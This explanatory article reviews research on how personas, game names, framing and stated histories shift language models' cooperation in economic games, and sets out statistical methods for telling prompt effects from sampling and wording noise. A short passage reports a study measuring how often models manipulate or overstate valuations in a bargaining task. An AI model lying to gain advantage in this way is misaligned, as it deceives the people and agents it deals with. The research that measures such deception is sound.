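# How personas, framing and stated histories change what language models choose in strategic games

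## The games, the prompts and three ways a prompt can change a choice

Researchers often test how cooperative or selfish a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) is by having it play a game from experimental economics. Its choices depend a good deal on the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A prompt may include a persona, which is text that tells the model who it is. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a short description of their character and had them play each other. The copies cooperated in 98.2% of decisions when the description was a paragraph, and in 23.0% when almost the same words were a bulleted list.

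This line of research began as a way to study people. In 2023 the economist John Horton proposed treating a language model as a simulated person, *Homo silicus*. A researcher could give it money, information and preferences and then place it in a scenario, much as theorists do with the perfectly rational *Homo economicus*. The first draft of his paper used GPT-3. The current version, *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026), uses dozens of newer models and still calls for confirming results with human subjects before believing them.

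In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, published in 2025, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play ten-round games against one another and against simple programmed players. GPT-4, the strongest of the five, did well in games that reward self-interest and badly in games that call for coordination. When a programmed player defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again.

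Researchers use the same games and prompts either to simulate a population or to measure a model's own dispositions. Those simulating a population want the persona to change the model's choices, but this effect is a problem for those measuring dispositions, because their results may reflect only the persona.

### The games

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Ye and colleagues used, the points are as follows, the first player's first:

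| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second player cooperates, the first player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the second player defects, the first earns 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting earns more either way, so a player who cares only about points in a single round does not need to guess what the other will do. For this reason, Robinson and Burden (2025) use defection as their benchmark of rational choice in *Framing the Game*, where they turn these payoffs into single-round stories for models to act in.

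A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. If both players cooperate, either can gain 2 points by switching to defection. If only one cooperates, that player can gain 1 point by switching. At the equilibrium each player gets 1 point, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

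Repetition changes the calculation because a player can respond to a defection in later rounds. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good, and every round has a chance *p* of being followed by another. A player who keeps cooperating can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points. A player who defects now gets 5 points once and then 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. At *p* = 0.99, the expected totals are 300 points for cooperating and 104 for defecting. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of how a longer record of past rounds affects cooperation, gives that 99% chance and sets long-run payoff as the goal. Cooperation is then an equilibrium, but so is both players always defecting.

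The argument for cooperating in a repeated game fails when both players know which round is last. In round 10 of 10, no later rounds remain in which cooperation could be rewarded, so both should defect. Cooperating in round 9 then earns nothing in round 10, so both should defect in round 9 as well, and so on back to the first round. Akata and colleagues told their models that the game would last ten rounds, as did Ye and colleagues, so the near-total cooperation of GPT-5.2 departs from the textbook prediction. People depart from it too. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* cites two experiments in which people played ten rounds with the same partner. They cooperated about 50–60% of the time at first, compared with 20–30% in one-shot games, and around 20% of the time in the final rounds.

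The public goods game creates the same conflict within a group. In the version that *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) describes, each of four players starts with 20 points and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. Suppose two players put in 20, one puts in 10 and one puts in nothing. The pot grows from 50 points to 80, and each player receives 20. The two full contributors finish with 20 points, the half contributor with 30, and the player who gave nothing with 40. Each point in the pot returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so a player earns the most by keeping everything, whatever the others do. But if all four had contributed everything, each would have finished with 32.

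Three other games turn up often:

- In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to take whatever comes. The dictator has nothing to fear or hope for in return, so guesses about the other player's behaviour cannot explain the choice.
- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share of a sum and a responder either accepts the split or refuses it, in which case both get nothing. A purely self-interested responder accepts any positive amount, so a self-interested proposer who expects that offers as little as possible.
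- In the trust game, the first player sends some money, the experimenter multiplies it (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back. A self-interested second player keeps it all, so sending anything is a bet on the other's character.

In these games, the cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which a player takes the action that helps the group but lowers the player's own payoff.

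### How a model plays

A language model works by continuing text, so the whole game has to be described to it in text. Akata and colleagues turned the payoff table into sentences ("if you choose this and the other player chooses that, you win so many points"). Each prompt combined these rules with a record of the rounds so far and a question asking for a choice. After each of the ten rounds, they added both players' choices and scores to the record. In such a set-up, the model keeps no memory between requests. Its only information about earlier rounds is the stated history, the record in the prompt, which an experimenter can edit or invent.

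Here is a prompt for the third round of a game, with invented wording but the same parts that Ye and colleagues used:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Persona | You are a careful trader who puts your own earnings first. |
| Rules | You and one other player each pick Cooperate or Defect, at the same time. There are 10 rounds. |
| Payoffs | If you both cooperate, 3 points each. If you both defect, 1 point each. If only one of you defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. |
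| Opponent | The other player is a language model that has received these same instructions. |
| Stated history | Round 1: you cooperated, the other player defected. Round 2: you both defected. |
| Task | Choose your action for round 3. |
| Answer format | Reply in JSON with two fields, "action" and "reason". |

JSON is a standard way of laying out data so that a program can read it. Experimenters often put the persona, and sometimes the rules, in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions and comes before the rest of the conversation.

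Researchers also make choices outside the prompt's text, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws from those probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely words. Ye and colleagues mostly used 0.3, which is fairly low but still lets the same prompt produce different answers when repeated.

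A prompt can also change the recorded choice through the program that reads the answer. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, if the program could not find a valid action after one retry, it recorded Defect. A change of layout that made badly formed answers more common would therefore lower the recorded cooperation rate, even though the model had not chosen to defect.

The other player can be a fixed opponent, meaning a program that follows a set rule, or another copy of the same model, which is called self-play. Ye and colleagues used one fixed opponent that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that picks at random, and one that plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move.

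### Presentation, goals and evidence

Changing any line of the sample prompt might change the model's choice. How to interpret the new choice depends on which line changed.

Some edits change only the presentation, such as writing the persona as a list instead of a paragraph, naming the options J and F instead of Cooperate and Defect, or putting the history in a table. They do not change the player's goal or what it can infer about the opponent, so a consistent player should ignore them. A model that does not ignore them has an unwanted sensitivity to presentation. Careful experimenters try to cancel out the most obvious of these effects. Robinson and Burden, for example, showed the model each story twice, swapping which option was labelled A and which B, in case it favoured one letter.

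Other edits assign a goal. A model that defects after reading that it is a selfish player has followed an instruction, so its defection is not a sign of a selfish disposition. Horton and colleagues found this compliance in dictator games. Models told to care only about equity picked the equal split, those told to care about efficiency picked the largest total, and those told to be self-interested took the most for themselves. With no such instruction, some models chose efficiently and others tended to be selfish, a difference that is more interesting to anyone studying the models themselves.

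Other edits supply evidence about the opponent, either in the stated history or in a description of the other player. Responding to this evidence can be sensible. GPT-4 began to cooperate again after a defection, as people do, when Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. But in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more points whoever the opponent is. Robinson and Burden's models still cooperated more with allies than with enemies in single-round stories. Their choices reflected either a goal besides their own payoff, such as treating friends well, or the associations of the words.

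*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) classifies changes differently. It separates design-level changes, which alter the simulation itself (such as the model or who interacts with whom), from representation-level changes, which present the same simulation in different words or another layout. This distinction is useful for checking whether a simulation is robust. Judging whether a response was reasonable, however, requires separating a new goal from new evidence, and both of those are design-level changes.

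Real prompts do not always fit one category. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares a cooperative persona with a selfish one, which appears to be a simple change of goal. But Qwen3 235B-A22B, an open-weight Chinese model, cooperated 7.2% of the time under the cooperative persona and 79.8% under the selfish one. xAI's Grok 4.20 also cooperated more under the selfish persona, by a smaller margin. The likeliest explanation in the paper is that the story about two prisoners leaves it unclear whether cooperating means helping the partner in crime or the interrogating authorities. If so, the two models adopted the goal but matched it to the wrong action.

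Rewording a game can also add a claim about it. Strictly, framing changes how a game is described but leaves its players, actions and payoffs the same. One of Ye and colleagues' framings describes cooperating as the safer choice and defecting as the riskier one. The payoffs imply the opposite, because a cooperator can get as little as 0 while a defector gets at least 1. A model that cooperates more under this wording may be relying on the false description.

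The hardest case is a game's name. Over two decades, economists have found that the name is often more than presentation for people, even though it looks like presentation alone.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published two experiments, one with American college students and one with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which the experimenters called the Wall Street Game for some and the Community Game for others. A table of earlier studies in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* lists cooperation as 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name, among 48 players over seven rounds. People asked to predict the players' choices expected the name to matter far less than it did. They relied on the players' reputations, which did not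 predict who would cooperate.

Later studies mostly found smaller effects. *Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) compared the names "Community Game" and "Stock Market Game" in a single round, and the same table lists a gap of 18.5 points among 448 players. It lists a gap of 10.7 points for *Playing a different game* (Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, 2020), which had 204 players. De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015), with 52 players and "Banker" as the rival name, found a gap of 8.9 points in the opposite direction. Results from public goods games are weaker still, with several null findings, and in *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) average contributions were significantly higher under the Wall Street name.

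The well-known figure of 34.6 points is therefore a poor guide to the usual effect of a name, because it came from a small sample and early differences had time to grow over seven rounds. An effect of about 10 to 20 points looks more realistic for a two-player game, with a fair chance of no effect.

Ellingsen and colleagues have the clearest evidence on why a game's name matters. The name's effect disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own action, and again when the players moved in turn. If the word "Community" made people want to cooperate, it should have worked there too. They conclude that the name changes what people expect of each other, because both players see it and each takes it as a hint about the other. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* supports this explanation, since its reversed effect vanished after the researchers controlled for the players' beliefs.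 So does *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game* (Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, 2020). Describing the choice as giving or as taking changed both behaviour and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not change behaviour in the dictator game, where the other player makes no choice to anticipate.

This account is open to doubt. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports an experiment with 188 people in Zurich. Participants contributed more under the Community name than under the Wall Street name in a ten-round public goods game, but not in a one-shot game. Preferences and beliefs both predicted contributions in the repeated game, and how much each mattered varied with the name. Columbus and colleagues propose a related mechanism, in which the name changes how much people see their interests as conflicting.

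An experimenter cannot avoid this problem by using neutral language either. Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean?*, gave a single-round prisoner's dilemma to 809 Americans online. People cooperated about as often under a neutral description as when told they were on a team with the other player, and clearly less often when told they were competitors setting prices in a market. The participants given no context seem to have assumed a cooperative one. A neutral prompt may likewise carry associations for a language model, even when it serves as the baseline.

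If a name influences people because it is evidence about the other player, a model might be justified in responding to one for the same reason, but only in some set-ups. In Ye and colleagues' self-play games, the prompt describes the opponent as another model with the same framing, so a model could reasonably expect a friendlier opponent when the description is friendly. In their games against programmed players, the prompt describes the opponent as following a fixed policy, so a friendly description is poor evidence of how it will play. In a dictator game, the description is no use as evidence because the other player makes no choice.

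## How to tell a prompt effect from noise

A model's cooperation rate can differ between two prompts even when the persona or frame being tested had no effect. The model might answer differently when given the same prompt again, or the new wording might matter for reasons unrelated to the persona or frame. It is worth debating whether a name like "Community Game" works as evidence or as a mere association only if its effect is clearly larger than these other differences.

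### Sources of variation

Repeated answers to one prompt differ because the software draws words at random, which produces sampling noise. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable word, so the answers should be identical, and mostly they are. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that parallel processing and batching requests can still cause some variation. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, set the temperature to zero and found that three models still gave different recommendations in 7.1% of comparisons between answers to an identical prompt.

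Setting the temperature to zero reduces only sampling noise. The results still depend on the wording, payoffs and model the experimenter happened to pick. Temperature zero can even exaggerate the effect of wording. If a model answers with a single word and has a 51% probability of cooperating and a 49% probability of defecting, it will cooperate every time at temperature zero. A rewording that reverses those probabilities will make it defect every time, so a 2-point change in probability looks like a 100-point change in behaviour.

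Choices also vary between prompts that mean the same thing but use different words (wording variance). Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) looked for this in the dictator game in *Benevolent Dictators?*. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and sent each one ten times, at temperature 1.0, to each of eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all of them old by now. This gave up to 100 splits per model in each setting. They also tried eight system prompts, eight amounts of money and eight units, changing one of these at a time.

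Most of the models usually split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28% on average in a meta-analysis the paper cites. Claude and DeepSeek almost always split it 50/50. Gemini's split varied a lot with small changes to the instructions, and it was far more generous when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". The paper plots these results without separating the spread between the ten instructions from the spread between the ten repeats, so it gives no figure for how much of the variation came from wording. Each model also converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so misreadings could account for some of the spread.

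Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, measured how much a game's story helps predict models' choices. They produced 40 versions of each of seven one-shot games, with the same rules and payoffs but different stories, and varied the amounts at stake within each version. They first predicted the choices of four models, including GPT-4.1 nano and Llama 3.1 70B, from the amounts alone. Adding the version as a predictor raised the share of variance explained by 0.076 on average when the models answered directly, and by 0.034 when they reasoned first. In games with an explicit two-by-two payoff table, like the prisoner's dilemma, the gain was 0.184 for direct answers and 0.017 after reasoning.

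The results look more alarming on their main measure, which compares a prediction rule learned from other versions of a game with one learned from the version in question, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The average was 0.05 for choices between lotteries, 0.46 for the public goods game and 0.53 for the dictator and trust games. But the measure sorts predictions into 20 narrow bins and counts a small shift into a neighbouring bin the same as a large one, so 0.53 does not mean that half of the choices changed. The ranking of the games is more informative. Wording mattered most in games whose stories bring fairness or trust to mind, and researchers use these games to measure a model's social preferences.

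In a repeated game, later rounds depend on earlier ones. A defection in round 2 becomes part of the history that both players read in round 3, and it can set off defection for the rest of the game. In self-play, the two players' choices also influence each other. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports 200,000 decisions from 10,000 ten-round games. The researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling whole games, because treating each decision as an independent observation would have made the results look more precise than they were.

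In the same study, the researchers multiplied every payoff by each of ten numbers from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the best responses and equilibria unchanged, but it changed how often the models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5's highest and lowest cooperation rates were 8 percentage points apart, while Grok 4.20's were 64 points apart, at 91% and 27%. Some gap between the highest and lowest of ten rates would appear by chance, so the researchers shuffled the multipliers among the games 2,000 times. The shuffled data rarely or never produced gaps as large as the real ones. Someone who tested Grok at only one scale could have concluded that it usually cooperates or that it usually defects, depending on the scale.

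Results may not carry over to a different game either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how manipulative they were in each of five tasks, including a public goods game and a bargaining game. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only six models, but the average gives no sign that manipulativeness is a stable trait.

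Finally, models differ in how they respond to the same edit. In the payoff-scaling study, model-specific responses accounted for three times as much variance as the response the models shared. However, two models from one company are not fully independent evidence. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of models that grade text, found that treating sibling models as independent overstated precision by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. Providers can also change the default settings they combine with a model, so a result applies to a particular version at a particular time.

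Haase and colleagues measured several of these sources together in a creativity task. Twelve models answered each of ten prompts 100 times, listing uses for a plastic bottle. For the originality of the ideas, differences between models accounted for 41% of the variance, prompts for 36%, model-specific reactions to the prompts for 12%, and variation between repeated answers to the same prompt for 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for only 4% and repeated answers for 34%. Some of the prompts contained real advice or a creative persona, so the 36% reflects more than differences in wording. The shares differed greatly between these two measures of the same answers, so researchers need to estimate them separately for a game.

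### Why more answers do not replace more wordings

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a competitive frame lowers cooperation. She writes one prompt with the frame and one without, and collects a thousand answers to each. This gives her a precise comparison of the two prompts, but the competitive prompt may also be longer, mention the payoffs later or contain a word that the model associates with defecting. Collecting more answers to the same prompts can't separate these differences from the effect of the frame. Psychologists call it the fixed-effect fallacy when a researcher treats a small sample of test items as if no others existed. Haase and colleagues see a similar error in studies that take a single answer as representative of a prompt, though more answers would fix that error.

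A simple model separates the parts:

choice = average + frame + wording + residual

The choice is 1 if the model cooperates and 0 if it defects. The frame term is the shift that all wordings of a frame have in common. The wording term is the extra shift from one particular phrasing, and the residual is the variation that remains between answers to that phrasing. With *k* wordings per frame and *n* answers per wording, the estimated difference between two frames has this standard error:

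standard error = √[2 × (*W*²/*k* + *R*²/(*kn*))]

Here *W* is the standard deviation between wordings and *R* is the standard deviation of the residual. The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate, and researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they take it seriously. Collecting more answers per wording shrinks only the part with *R*, so reducing the part with *W* requires more wordings.

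Suppose a study compares two frames, each with 5 wordings and 40 answers per wording, for 200 answers per frame. Cooperation is near 50%, so a single choice has a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Suppose also that cooperation rates vary between wordings of the same frame with a standard deviation of 0.15, so roughly two thirds of wordings fall within 15 percentage points of their frame's average.

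A researcher who ignores the wordings treats the 200 answers per frame as independent and gets a standard error of √(2 × 0.25/200) = 0.05. To account for differences between wordings, she splits the variance of 0.25 into 0.15² = 0.0225 between wordings and 0.2275 within them. The standard error is then √[2 × (0.0225/5 + 0.2275/200)], or about 0.106, the same as she would get from about 44 independent answers per frame. If cooperation differs by 15 points between the frames, the difference falls from 3.0 standard errors to 1.4. With only five wordings per frame, a difference at least that large would appear about one time in five even if the frame had no effect.

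The table applies the same assumptions to other designs:

| Wordings per frame | Answers per wording | Standard error, ignoring wordings | Standard error, counting wordings | A 15-point difference, in correct standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.213 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.050 | 0.106 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 2.2 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 2.6 |

With a thousand answers to one wording of each frame, the 15-point difference looks like 6.7 standard errors, but it is really 0.7 once variation between wordings is included. Nobody could detect this mistake from the experiment's data, because estimating the spread between wordings requires more than one wording of a frame. Spreading 200 answers over 20 wordings instead of five gives a much better estimate, and the only extra work is writing the prompts.

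Using the same sentence templates in both frames and changing only the framing words can also help. Any effect a template has equally in both frames then cancels out of the difference between them. The remaining noise from the templates is the variation in the frame's effect from one template to the next.

The 0.15 is an assumption, and the true figure will vary by model and game. It can probably be much larger, since Ye and colleagues' games showed a gap of 75 points between a paragraph and a bulleted list. That is why their robustness audits rerun a whole simulation in several equivalent formats. The figure can probably also be close to zero, since Claude 3 Haiku almost always split equally.

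### The paraphrase baseline

Researchers can also measure the effect of rewording as a baseline. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this with 919 medical exam questions. When they swapped the patient's gender, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence, it did so in 14.1%. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the 14.9% is no evidence that the model is especially sensitive to gender.

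Their explanation comes from causal inference. An experimenter can't change only the gender in a text, because changing the words also alters the sentence in other ways. Every edit is therefore a compound treatment, which combines the variable of interest with the wording used to express it. Personas have the same problem. Adding "You are selfish" to a prompt assigns a motive, but it also adds a sentence, addresses the model as a character and introduces a word with bad associations. Any of these could affect the model's choice.

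To be a fair comparison, a paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit under study. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one medical question in 6% of cases when Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), and in 14% of cases when they paraphrased 60%. An edit's effect would therefore look too small next to a heavier paraphrase and too large next to a lighter one.

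Their main test compares the two kinds of change prompt by prompt. For prompt *i*, let *p* be the original, *p*′ the version with the targeted edit and *p*″ the paraphrase. Let *d* measure the distance between the answer probabilities that two versions produce. The test uses the difference

Δᵢ = *d*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ′) − *d*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ″)

and checks whether its average over all prompts is greater than zero. To do so, it divides the average by its standard error, in a one-sided paired t-test. The pairing matters because some prompts leave the model close to undecided, and almost any edit will move it. Comparing the edit and the paraphrase on the same prompt removes that difference between prompts. One of their choices for *d*, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

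Measures like this are more sensitive than a flip rate, which is the share of cases where the answer changes. If an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence registers the shift, but the flip rate may not, because "yes" is still the most likely answer. In the researchers' simulations, the divergence reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than it would have by chance. In a game, an experimenter who recorded only the most common choice would likewise miss such a fall in the probability of cooperating. Some providers, including Anthropic, do not disclose these probabilities, and the probability of the next word means little if the model reasons at length before it chooses. In those cases, experimenters can ask many times and compare cooperation rates.

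Yang and colleagues then reanalysed an earlier study that reported that language models react to a patient's gender and to the style of a medical message. They used 100 patient descriptions, four kinds of edit, three questions, two Llama models and five measures, which makes 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, five were significant, all involving added colourful language and all from the smaller model. The researchers also compared the edits with sampling noise alone, which is the variation from repeating the same prompt. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded this noise, but 12 of those 14 failed the comparison with paraphrases, so relying on repeated prompts alone would have led to the wrong conclusion in those 12.

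Some effects do pass this test. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller Llama model changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase. They also found a real directional bias in short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds that Qwen3-32B assigned to "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 38%. But the model usually favored one answer strongly, so the gender change flipped its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did.

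None of these data come from games. They show that the mistake is possible and offer a way to avoid it, but they don't show how many published effects of personas or frames would fail the same test. An edit that fails the test may still have an effect, because a hundred descriptions are too few to detect small effects, and a paraphrase that slightly changes the meaning makes the test too strict.

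Comparing only the size of changes can also miss a consistent effect. Suppose half of the paraphrases raise cooperation by 10 points and half lower it by 10, while a selfish persona lowers it by 10 points in every wording. A test on the size of these changes finds no difference between them, even though the paraphrases have no effect on average and the persona consistently lowers cooperation. When theory predicts a direction, as it does for most personas, researchers should estimate the signed difference, averaged over many wordings. Yang and colleagues recommend a regression for such cases, and the regression is what revealed the direction of the bias in the biographies.

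### Framing effects that exceeded a baseline

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models' advice changes when the same probability appears as a gain or as a loss, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. They could answer yes, no or uncertain. In a follow-up, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each answered every prompt three times. Answers disagreed in 34.3% of comparisons between frames and in 7.1% of comparisons within the same frame.

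The 7.1% is the disagreement between answers to an identical prompt, so the comparison rules out sampling noise but not wording variance. Other results make a real framing effect likely. Disagreement between frames was nearly the same with a conversational rewrite of each scenario (34.2%) as with the original template (36.8%). In the main experiment with seven models, when the frame changed from gain to loss, at least 92% of the changes in answers were toward "no", either from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no". Random sensitivity to wording would not produce this pattern. Disagreement also fell to 6.7% when the prompt stated both probabilities. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%.

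Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, did compare frames with paraphrases. They gave three small models decisions between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. Value-tinted framing retells the situation so that it favours certain values. Temporal framing stresses short-term or long-term consequences, and vividness makes an option more concrete. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed, with the figure for paraphrases in brackets:

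| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Temporal | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

On average, value-tinted and temporal framing changed more decisions than paraphrasing did in all three models. Vivid wording did not, although changes that came with a large shift in the answer probabilities were somewhat more common with vivid wording than with paraphrases (13.2% against 10.1% for Qwen). There were exceptions to these averages, such as in moral dilemmas, where temporal framing changed fewer decisions than paraphrasing did for both Llama and Mistral.

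However, the comparison favours the frames, because Hwang and colleagues first recorded which option a model preferred and then used a frame that pushed it towards the other, whereas a paraphrase isn't aimed at either option. The figures therefore show how often a frame aimed against a model's preference can change its choice. A frame chosen without knowledge of that preference would probably have less effect. Some of the value-laden versions also seem to alter the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a reader could reasonably judge the two posts differently.

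The bargaining task in Zaman and colleagues' study is the one most like the games in this literature. Two copies of a model divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each claims to value them, so a model gains by overstating its valuation unless there is a penalty. The study uses five instructions, ranging from a demand for honesty to permission to misrepresent. These instructions change what the player may do or should aim for, so they are closer to an assigned goal than to framing, which is the researchers' term for them.

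Most of the study used one wording for each instruction. For the bargaining task and a sales task, the researchers wrote two more wordings and preregistered a rerun, fixing the criteria for success before they collected the data. In the bargaining task, the slopes that relate the five instructions to the rate of lying were 0.095, 0.092 and 0.078 for the three sets of wordings. The largest was 1.2 times the smallest, and the criterion allowed up to four times. Three wordings at one level of incentive and difficulty are a limited check, but they are good evidence that the effect did not depend on one particular wording. By contrast, in one experiment where models learned their opponent's identity, the effect shrank after changes to the prompts.

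### Designing an experiment on a prompt

These results suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to test a persona, frame or history in a game:

1. **Write several paraphrases for every condition and check them.** Twenty wordings with ten answers each are better than five with forty. A second person should confirm that the payoffs, actions and goal are the same in all of them. Zaman and colleagues also checked that their new wordings had not introduced any talk of rewards or penalties. Incidental details deserve the same care, since a model may infer something about the situation from them.

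2. **Use the run as the unit of analysis.** Calculate one cooperation rate for each complete game, or resample whole games. In self-play, both players belong to the same unit.

3. **Pair the random seeds.** A seed is the number that starts the software's random draws. In the payoff-scaling study, each game had counterparts at all ten scales with the same personas and the same requested seeds. Comparing matched games can remove some of the sampling noise, though it does nothing about wording variance.

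4. **Fit a mixed-effects model.** This kind of regression estimates the frame's effect while allowing each wording and each run to have its own average. If the same templates appear in both frames, it should also let the frame's effect differ by template. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026), which compares people and language models on illusions about time, uses a model of this kind with a separate term for each template. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that standard errors can be too small by a factor of three or more when researchers ignore such groupings. With only a few wordings, the analysis also needs a small-sample correction.

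5. **Correct for the number of comparisons.** If no edit has any effect, 120 tests at the 5% level will still produce six false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so that Yang and colleagues required about 0.004 in each group of 12. Naming a few main comparisons in advance keeps the threshold from becoming too strict. *JudgeSense* has four and treats the rest as exploratory.

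6. **Use an equivalence test before claiming that an edit has no effect.** A non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. The researcher first names the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 points, and claims equivalence only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5. This is demanding. Under the assumptions of the worked example, it would take more than 60 wordings per frame, even if the observed difference were exactly zero.

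7. **Report each model separately.** In the payoff-scaling study, cooperation averaged over the five models varied by 15 points across the scales, less than it did in three of the models taken alone. In one analysis, the shared effect of scale was no longer significant once the researchers left out Grok, although every remaining model still responded to the scale in its own way.

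## Personas: assigned motives, personality traits and occupations

A persona can take a model from cooperating in almost every round to never cooperating, a far larger change than sampling noise would produce. The change is harder to interpret, because most of the personas in these experiments also specify what the model should care about, so the exact wording of the prompt matters. Some prompts assign a motive outright, while others describe a personality or name an occupation and often include a motive too.

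### Assigned motives

An early test used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, wrote fifteen role descriptions, three for each of five groups. Each role played a six-round prisoner's dilemma against programmed partners and a one-shot dictator game. The table gives part of one description from each group, the average cooperation rate in the first game, and the average donation in the second on a scale from 0 to 1:

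| Group | Role description ("You are ...") | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | "a selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others" | 67% | 0.44 |
| Cooperative | "a helpful and cooperative individual who values teamwork" | 62% | 0.38 |
| Control | "a participant in a psychology experiment" | 56% | 0.18 |
| Selfish | "a cunning strategist who prioritizes your own well-being and success" | 41% | 0.05 |
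| Competitive | "a fiercely competitive athlete, driven by the desire to win at any cost" | 34% | 0.03 |

Because models react to incidental features of a prompt, Phelps and Russell combined each description with 30 randomly drawn sets of such features, including capital letters, the labels of the two options, the partner's pronoun and whether the model had to explain its choice. This produced 450 simulated participants. Each played 72 prisoner's dilemmas, three for every combination of four partners, three versions of GPT-3.5 and two temperatures, for a total of 32,400 games.

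The incidental features and the choice of description within a group made a large difference. In the statistical model, after allowing for group, partner and model version, the participants' cooperativeness still varied with a standard deviation of 0.99 in log-odds. An increase of one standard deviation would raise a 50% probability of cooperating to 73%. By comparison, the gap between the altruistic and competitive groups is 33 percentage points, so a study with a single prompt for each group could easily have put neighbouring groups in the wrong order.

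The results convincingly supported three of the researchers' ten hypotheses. Players given cooperative roles cooperated more than those given selfish and competitive ones. They also cooperated more with partners who started by cooperating than with a tit-for-tat player who started by defecting. The third hypothesis was that cooperation would be higher in repeated games than in one-shot games, but the repeated game was a prisoner's dilemma and the one-shot game was a dictator game, so the difference may have nothing to do with repetition.

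Phelps and Russell expected the selfish roles to cooperate least, whoever the partner was, but the competitive roles cooperated less in all three versions of the model. This makes some sense, because a player who only wants to beat the other should always defect, while a player who wants money may do better by cooperating. In this game, mutual cooperation paid each player $5, mutual defection paid each $3, and a lone defector got $7 while the other player got nothing. Against a tit-for-tat partner who starts by cooperating, a player earns $32 by cooperating until the last round and $22 by always defecting.

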